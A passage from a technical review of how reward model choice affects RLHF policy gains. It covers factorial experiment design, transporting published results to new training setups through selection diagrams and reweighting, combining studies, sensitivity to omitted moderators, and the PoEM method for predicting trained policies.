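The choice of reward models can matter more than their number. For a fixed amount of noise, raising the standard deviation of accuracy across reward models from 2.6 to 10 points improves the estimate of the slope as much as using 15 times as many reward models. Repeated runs help less when their results agree closely. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, runs with the same reward model had a typical standard deviation of about 0.01 in gold reward, compared with 0.04 for the averages of different reward models. Repeated runs help more when training is unstable.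 On WildChat prompts, the three runs with internlm2-1.8b-reward averaged −0.689 with a standard deviation of 0.924.

Causal forests, a machine learning method for finding moderators, would need far more data. A causal forest averages many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits the cases into groups between which the effect of reward model accuracy on the gain seems to differ most. It can find combinations of moderators that nobody thought to include in a regression. But every group must contain reward models of both high and low accuracy, and no unmeasured factor must influence both accuracy and the gain.

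Four factors with two levels each define 16 groups. Estimating a correlation of 0.3 to within about 0.2 in every group would take some 1,300 runs in total. Those runs would also have to come from many independent setups, because in the present literature a decision tree that splits on online DPO only separates the study by Raychev and colleagues from the others.

### An experiment that separates the factors

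A factorial experiment runs every combination of its factors, so the factors vary independently. Crossing six reward models with two optimizers, two sets of prompts, two starting policies and two KL budgets takes $6 \times 2^4 = 96$ runs.

The six reward models could come from two lineages, one matching each starting policy, with each lineage trained on three amounts of preference data. Because only the amount of data changes within a lineage, differences in accuracy there are easy to interpret. The design also separates the effect of accuracy from the effect of matching the starting policy, and three levels are enough to show whether moderate accuracy is best. The gold reward should come from people, or at least from a model family unrelated to any of the reward models.

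Best-of-n has no KL coefficient, so an experiment that crosses the optimizer with the budget has to set the best-of-n budget through the number of answers sampled. Choosing the best of 20 answers moves the policy at most about 2 nats of KL divergence from its starting point, and choosing the best of 1,100 moves it at most about 6. The policy gradient runs could stop at the same two distances. To study larger budgets, the experimenters could compare two training methods, such as online DPO and RLOO.

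A half fraction uses only eight of the 16 settings, for a total of 48 runs:

| Optimizer | Prompts | Policy | KL budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Familiar | A | Tight |
| Best-of-n | Familiar | B | Loose |
| Best-of-n | New | A | Loose |
| Best-of-n | New | B | Tight |
| Policy gradient | Familiar | A | Loose |
| Policy gradient | Familiar | B | Tight |
| Policy gradient | New | A | Tight |
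| Policy gradient | New | B | Loose |

Each level of a factor appears equally often with each level of every other, so the experiment still provides an estimate of how each factor changes the accuracy slope. These estimates are valid only if no combination of three factors has its own effect on the slope. The experiment also cannot separate the joint effects of some pairs of factors from those of other pairs. For example, the four settings that combine best-of-n with a tight budget or policy gradient with a loose one are the same four that combine familiar prompts with policy A or new prompts with policy B. If accuracy matters more in those settings, the reason could be the pairing of optimizer and budget or the pairing of prompts and policy.

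This is a serious loss, because both explanations are plausible. Errors in a reward model may become dangerous only when a strong optimizer also has a loose budget. In the experiments by Ivison and colleagues, the same change of prompts affected two policies very differently. Running the other eight settings later would distinguish between the two explanations.

The half fraction is also less precise. The repeated PPO runs by Malik and colleagues suggest a standard deviation of about 0.8 points per run. In each setting, the effect of accuracy is the gain with the most accurate reward models minus the gain with the least accurate. If one factor changed this effect by 1.1 points, the full experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The half fraction would have the same chance only if the change were 1.5 points. Both designs would easily detect a change as large as the lineage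 result in *RewardBench 2*, where the effect differed by 7.6 points between the two optimizers. Both would be less likely to detect a given change if individual reward models' results varied across settings as erratically as those of internlm2-1.8b-reward did.

Each of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU hours. At that rate, 96 training runs would take about 74,000 GPU hours, compared with 55,000 for their entire project. If best-of-n is one of the two optimizers, only 48 of the runs need training, and the full experiment would take about 37,000 GPU hours plus the compute for sampling.

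## Predicting the effect in a new training setup

A developer who can't run a factorial experiment that takes tens of thousands of GPU hours may still want to know whether a published comparison of two reward models would give the same result in a different training setup. Statisticians call this problem transportability. They study when experimental results from one population determine the effect in another, where nobody has run the experiment.

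Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well for people of the same age in both cities, the effect in New York is the average of the Los Angeles effects for each age group, weighted by each group's share of New York's population.

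Now suppose the trial recorded language skills instead of age. These skills vary with age but don't change how well the treatment works. If New Yorkers have better skills only because they learn them younger, and the two cities have the same age distribution, the average effect from Los Angeles applies to New York unchanged. Reweighting by language skills would then give a wrong answer. If New Yorkers have better skills because they are older, applying that average unchanged would be wrong. Both explanations can fit the same data, so Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transport requires causal knowledge the data alone cannot supply.

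### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim record this knowledge in a selection diagram, where arrows run from causes to effects. A square node points to each variable whose causes might work differently in the two populations. Leaving out a square is a stronger claim than including one, because it means assuming that the same process determines the variable in both populations.

A reasonable diagram for policy training has arrows from the reward model, starting policy, prompts and optimizer to both the KL divergence reached and the gain. Another arrow runs from the KL divergence reached to the gain. The penalty coefficient needs an arrow only to the KL divergence reached, if Gao and colleagues are right that a penalty works like early stopping. The squares then depend on how the developer's setup (the target) differs from the published one (the source):

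| Square points to | What may differ | What to do with the source results |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | How labs choose reward models | Use them unchanged, if the source experiment assigned the reward models |
| Prompts | The mix of prompts | Reweight by type of prompt |
| KL divergence reached | How far each reward model moves the policy | Reweight by the distances reached in the target |
| Gain | Something missing from the diagram | Nothing, since the effect has to come from target data |

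A set of variables is sufficient for transport if holding it constant, along with the reward model, blocks every path from a square to the gain. Holding a variable constant usually blocks the paths through it. The exception is a variable where two arrows meet head to head, because holding it constant opens that path. If the variables in the set are measured before training, the transport formula for the average effect of a swap is

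$$\Delta^* = \sum_z p^*(z)\,\Delta(z)$$

where $\Delta(z)$ is the effect that the source experiment found in stratum $z$, such as one type of prompt, and $p^*(z)$ is that stratum's share of the target.

More complicated diagrams can require several steps of reweighting. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure that finds a valid formula for any selection diagram that allows one. If the procedure fails, the diagram's assumptions are too weak for transport, however much data the researchers collect.

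### Reweighting by type of prompt

Suppose that a swap between two reward models adds 3 points on chat prompts and costs 1 point on mathematics prompts. These invented effects give different answers for different targets:

| Share of chat prompts | Calculation | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 | +2.2 |
| 30% | 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 | +0.2 |
| 10% | 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 | −0.6 |

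The swap helps if more than a quarter of the prompts are chat prompts. A developer can check this by counting prompts, without new training runs.

The strata have to be based on what changes the effect. Suppose the researchers had sorted the prompts by length instead of subject. If 90% of the short prompts in the source are chat, the swap adds 2.6 points on short prompts there. If only 20% of the short prompts in the target are chat, the swap subtracts 0.2 points on them. Length has the same role here as language skills in the trial, and reweighting by it would apply the wrong effects to the target.

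### When prompts share a policy

Best-of-n chooses a response to each prompt separately, so the reweighted effect of +0.2 can be right for a developer whose prompts are 30% chat. This still requires both the chat prompts and the mathematics prompts to be similar across the two setups.

In policy gradient training, prompts may influence each other, so changing the training mix can change the effects within each stratum. Wen and colleagues found hints of this with PPO. For example, a training set with 70% mathematics gives the policy more chances to exploit the new reward model's mistakes on mathematics and fewer to learn from its greater accuracy on chat. If the effects became +1 on chat and −2 on mathematics, the swap would lower performance by 1.1 points at 30% chat. The transport formula would still predict a gain of 0.2, even with perfect measurements from the source.

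Statisticians call this interference, because the treatment of one case affects the outcome of another. One remedy is to count a whole training run as a single case and the training mix as a property of the run. But then runs with 80% chat are no longer evidence about runs with 30% chat, so the developer needs source runs with a mix similar to the new setup's.

The problem does not arise if only the users' questions change after training. The two policies are then fixed, so an experimenter can reweight their chat and mathematics scores for any mix of questions, whichever optimizer trained them. To learn how much the training mix matters, the experimenter could train a policy with each reward model on each of several mixes, then score every policy separately on chat and mathematics.

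### Reweighting by KL divergence

Accounting for the KL divergence the policy reaches requires a different formula, because the reward model influences that divergence. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss the same problem for a biological marker, such as cholesterol, through which a drug affects heart disease. In such cases, the weights must come from the target separately for each treatment.

Take these invented results, where the last two columns show how far the policy moves in the target:

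| Reward model | Gain at 10 nats | Gain at 20 nats | Target runs ending at 10 nats | Target runs ending at 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | 3 | 4 | 100% | 0% |
| $a_1$ | 5 | 2 | 50% | 50% |

The predicted gain is 3 with $a_0$ and 3.5 with $a_1$, so the swap adds half a point. If the developer pooled the target runs and gave both reward models the same weights, 75% and 25%, the predicted effect would double to one point.

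To get these weights, the developer has to train with both reward models in the target setup, and could then measure the gain directly. The formula therefore saves effort only when the gain takes much more work to measure than the KL divergence, as it does when people judge the answers. The developer also has to hold the starting policy constant, because comparing different policies at equal KL divergence introduces bias.

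### Settings that nobody has tested

Transport also requires positivity, meaning that every type of case in the target has some chance of appearing in the source. If 20% of the source prompts and 70% of the target prompts are mathematics, each mathematics result from the source gets a weight of 3.5. If the source has no mathematics prompts, there are no mathematics results to reweight.

Estimates are also imprecise when one type of prompt makes up a very small share of the sample. With 980 chat prompts and 20 mathematics prompts, the precision of an estimate for a target with 70% mathematics depends almost entirely on those 20. If results vary equally within both types, the estimate is only as precise as one from 41 prompts in the target's own proportions.

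If all the source results use best-of-n, predicting the effect under PPO violates positivity completely, because none of the results cover PPO. The two optimizers also overlap little in KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tried best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples per prompt, which moves the policy about 10 nats, while Chen and colleagues let PPO runs reach 20 nats. Even at the same KL divergence, the two optimizers can give different gold rewards.

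Reweighting also cannot reverse the sign of the source effects if they all have the same sign. If a swap helps on every type of prompt under best-of-n, every weighted average of those effects is positive. In *RewardBench 2*, changing a reward model's lineage from Tulu to Llama improved the best-of-16 results but made the PPO results worse. A developer with only the best-of-16 results could not have predicted that loss by reweighting strata where the change helped.

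Predictions for much larger policies also require extrapolation, because the policies in the ten studies compared earlier had at most 13 billion parameters. Raychev and colleagues found that policies trained with an answer-only judge went from 35 rating points behind those trained with a reasoning judge to 302 points ahead as policy size grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A straight line through their four results rises by about 82 points with each doubling in size and predicts a lead of about 530 points at 70 billion parameters. A curve that levels off at 8 billion predicts about 300. The data don't show which prediction is right, or rule out a decline.

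Positivity must also hold for combinations of factors. The ten studies cover both online DPO and chat prompts, but the only study that used online DPO used creative writing prompts. A developer who plans to use online DPO for chat must therefore either assume that the optimizer's effect does not depend on the prompts or run a new experiment.

Software engineering researchers have a similar problem, because students are easier to recruit for experiments than senior developers. Frattini and colleagues propose transport methods and compare two of them in their simulation of AI-assisted code review. One reweights the participants' results. The other fits a line relating performance to experience in each treatment group, then averages the predicted differences over the target population. Across 50 simulations, the estimates from both methods were centered near the true effect, but those from reweighting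 varied much more.

Frattini and colleagues advise researchers whose experiment already has many students to recruit a few senior engineers instead of more students. By the same reasoning, a developer of large models would benefit more from a few training runs with a large policy than from many additional runs with small ones. The proposal is only a partial precedent, since Frattini and colleagues leave real experiments to future work. They also note that few researchers use these methods even in medicine, where the methods originated.

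### Combining several studies

Combining several source studies can fill some of the gaps. *Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis* (Dahabreh, Petito and colleagues, 2019) describes two trials of the same blood pressure drugs, one in patients with mild hypertension and one in patients with severe hypertension. Together the trials can cover a target population that includes both kinds of patient, which neither could cover alone. Similarly, one could combine a study of chat prompts with a study of mathematics prompts to predict the effect of a reward model swap under best-of-n for a mixed set of prompts.

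An ordinary meta-analysis would weight the two studies by their precision instead of their relevance to the target. Suppose the chat study finds an effect of +3 with a standard error of 0.2, and the mathematics study finds −1 with a standard error of 0.4. The usual weights are proportional to one divided by the squared standard error, or 80% and 20% here, so the pooled effect is +2.2. That is far too high for a developer with 30% chat prompts, whose effect is +0.2, and a larger chat study would push the pooled estimate higher still.

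The meta-regression described earlier can estimate how the effect varies with the type of prompt, but someone still has to average its predictions over the target's prompts. Dahabreh and colleagues do this with individual results from each trial and a sample of the target population's characteristics, which need not include treatments or outcomes. For reward models, the sample could be a list of the developer's training prompts, and the individual results would be scores for each prompt, which papers rarely publish.

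With several studies, we can also check the assumptions. If the effect within each stratum is the same everywhere, studies that cover the same stratum should find similar effects. If two studies find effects of +3 and −2 on similar chat prompts, their results cannot both transport to the same target. Similar results are weaker evidence for the assumption than conflicting results are against it, because the studies may share something that the target lacks, such as small policies.

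*Efficient and robust methods for causally interpretable meta-analysis* (2019) presents an estimator that uses one model for outcomes and another for how cases in the trials differ from those in the target. With enough data, it gives the right answer even if one of the two models is wrong.

Sources can also supply different parts of a causal chain. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) gives an example of an effect that can be determined from two studies together but not from either alone. In policy training, one study might match the target setup in how the KL divergence reached depends on the reward model, while another matches it in how gain depends on KL divergence. If the diagram justifies both claims, a developer could use the first study for the KL divergence reached and the second for the gain at each divergence.

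Comparing reward models that never appeared in the same study requires a shared reference point. Ung and colleagues compare the psoriasis drug etanercept with a placebo by using two trials that both included a third drug, ustekinumab. The same approach works for two reward models, A and B, if each study also includes reward model C:

| Study | Gain with C | Gain with the other reward model | Advantage over C |
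|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 (A) | +2 |
| 2 | 7 | 7.5 (B) | +0.5 |

In this invented example, A is 1.5 points better than B relative to C, although B's raw gain is 1.5 points higher than A's. Gains in study 2 are higher in general, perhaps because its policy was easier to improve. The comparison relative to C assumes only that B's advantage over C would be the same in study 1, after allowing for measured differences. Comparing raw gains requires the stronger assumption that B's gain would be the same.

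GRM-Llama-3.2-3B could serve as the shared reward model for comparing the two RLOO studies, by Razin et al. and Shang et al. But its advantage over other reward models varied with the starting policy, so the comparison would also need matching starting policies.

### Allowing for an unmeasured moderator

A developer can rarely be sure that the strata include every moderator. Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, calculate how much error an omitted one could cause. If the effect changes linearly with the omitted moderator, then

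$$\text{true effect} = \text{transported effect} + \beta\,\delta$$

where $\beta$ is the change in the effect for each unit of the moderator, and $\delta$ is the difference in the moderator's average between the target and the source, after adjusting for measured factors. An omitted factor does no harm if it does not change the effect or if it has the same average in both places.

Suppose the source studies did not report how long they trained, and a developer plans runs up to eight times as long, which is three doublings. If each doubling changes the effect of the swap by at most 0.5 points, the prediction is off by at most 1.5 points. The predicted effect at 80% chat, +2.2 points, could then be as low as +0.7 or as high as +3.7, so the swap still helps. At 30% chat, the predicted effect is +0.2 points, and the range is −1.3 to +1.7. Sampling error widens both ranges further.

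Choosing a limit for $\beta$ is difficult. In one simulation by Asiaee and colleagues, the range of possible errors excluded the true effect whenever they assumed a moderator weaker than the real one. They suggest using measured factors as a guide. They score a moderator by multiplying the share of the remaining variation in effects that it explains by the share of the remaining difference between source and target that it explains. If reversing the sign of the effect would take a score of 0.04 and the strongest measured factor scores 0.02, an omitted moderator would have to score twice as high as that factor.

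This comparison works poorly when the factor of interest never varies in the source. If every source study uses best-of-n, we can't learn from them how strongly PPO would change the effect, and the influence of prompts or policy size may be a bad guide to it. The scores also assume that the adjusted difference in the moderator is the same in every stratum.

*Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial* (2022) varies the outcomes themselves instead of describing the omitted moderators. For a reward model swap, we could ask how far the effect in the target setup would have to differ from the transported estimate to change the decision. At 80% chat, the swap stops being worthwhile only if that estimate is at least 2.2 points too high, whatever the cause.

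### Predicting the trained policy

Harm-aware accuracy uses a reward model's scores to predict gains before training. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) instead approximates the policy that a new reward model would produce, using existing policies. Those policies must have been trained from the same starting policy on different rewards.

The method relies on the exact solution to the training objective. Let $m_k(y)$ be the factor by which training on reward $k$ multiplied the probability of answer $y$. If a new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, with weights $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and so on, its optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

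$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; m_1(y)^{\alpha_1}\; m_2(y)^{\alpha_2} \cdots$$

Suppose the starting policy gives answers A and B equally often. One trained policy gives A 90% of the time, or odds of 9 to 1, and another gives it 20% of the time, or odds of 1 to 4. With a weight of one half on each, the predicted odds are $\sqrt{9 \times 1/4} = 1.5$, so the predicted policy gives A 60% of the time.

Hamidieh and colleagues find the weights for an unfamiliar reward by scoring a small set of answers with it. They then fit those scores using how much each existing policy has raised or lowered the answers' log probabilities. Coverage is the share of variation in the scores that this fit explains on other prompts, and it indicates whether to trust the prediction. They generate text by combining the policies' probabilities one token at a time.

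They tested the method by comparing its predicted policies with policies produced by the training it was meant to replace. When the reward was a weighted sum of reward model scores, the predicted policies' gain in reward was 78–108% of the trained policies' gain. On mathematics problems with rewards for correctness and length, the predicted policies' accuracy was within 1.3 points of the trained policies', and their average answer length was within 15 tokens.

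Predictions for rewards outside the original set were less reliable. The team predicted the result of training on an 8-billion-parameter reward model from policies trained on other reward models:

| Method | Share of the actual rise in reward |
|---|---|
| Five policies, from smaller reward models in the same family | About 100% |
| Nine policies, from other groups' reward models | 60% |
| Best-of-16 from the starting policy | 70% |

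The five smaller reward models were trained on the same preference data as the large one, so their success may not extend to an unrelated reward model. For the nine unrelated reward models, best-of-16 came closer to the actual rise and needed no trained policies, though it required scoring every candidate answer with the large reward model.

Coverage helped identify bad predictions. Hamidieh and colleagues counted a prediction as a failure if it achieved less than half the rise in reward and was no closer to the trained policy than the starting policy was. Three of the 23 predictions with higher coverage failed, compared with 15 of the 27 with lower coverage.

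To predict the effect of swapping reward models, a developer could construct a policy for each one and compare the policies' gold rewards. Hamidieh and colleagues did not test this, since they measured the rise in the reward used for training, not in gold reward. The comparison could also show a false difference if the constructed policies have uneven errors. For example, if two reward models would each raise gold reward by 5 points, but the constructed policies achieve 100% and 60% of that rise, one reward model will wrongly appear 2 points better.

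PoEM predicts the result of a new reward when the starting policy, prompts and training method stay the same, whereas the transport formula predicts the effect of a particular swap in a new setting. The language models in PoEM's tests had only 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, and the team did not try longer training or new prompt mixes, so experiments with larger policies or stronger optimization are still needed.

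Rare reward model errors are a particular weakness of the prediction. In the earlier example of a reward model with 99.98% accuracy, the starting policy gives the one overrated answer once in 10,000 times, so a sample of 2,000 answers would miss it 82% of the time. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that coverage can remain high in such a case while the prediction fails badly.
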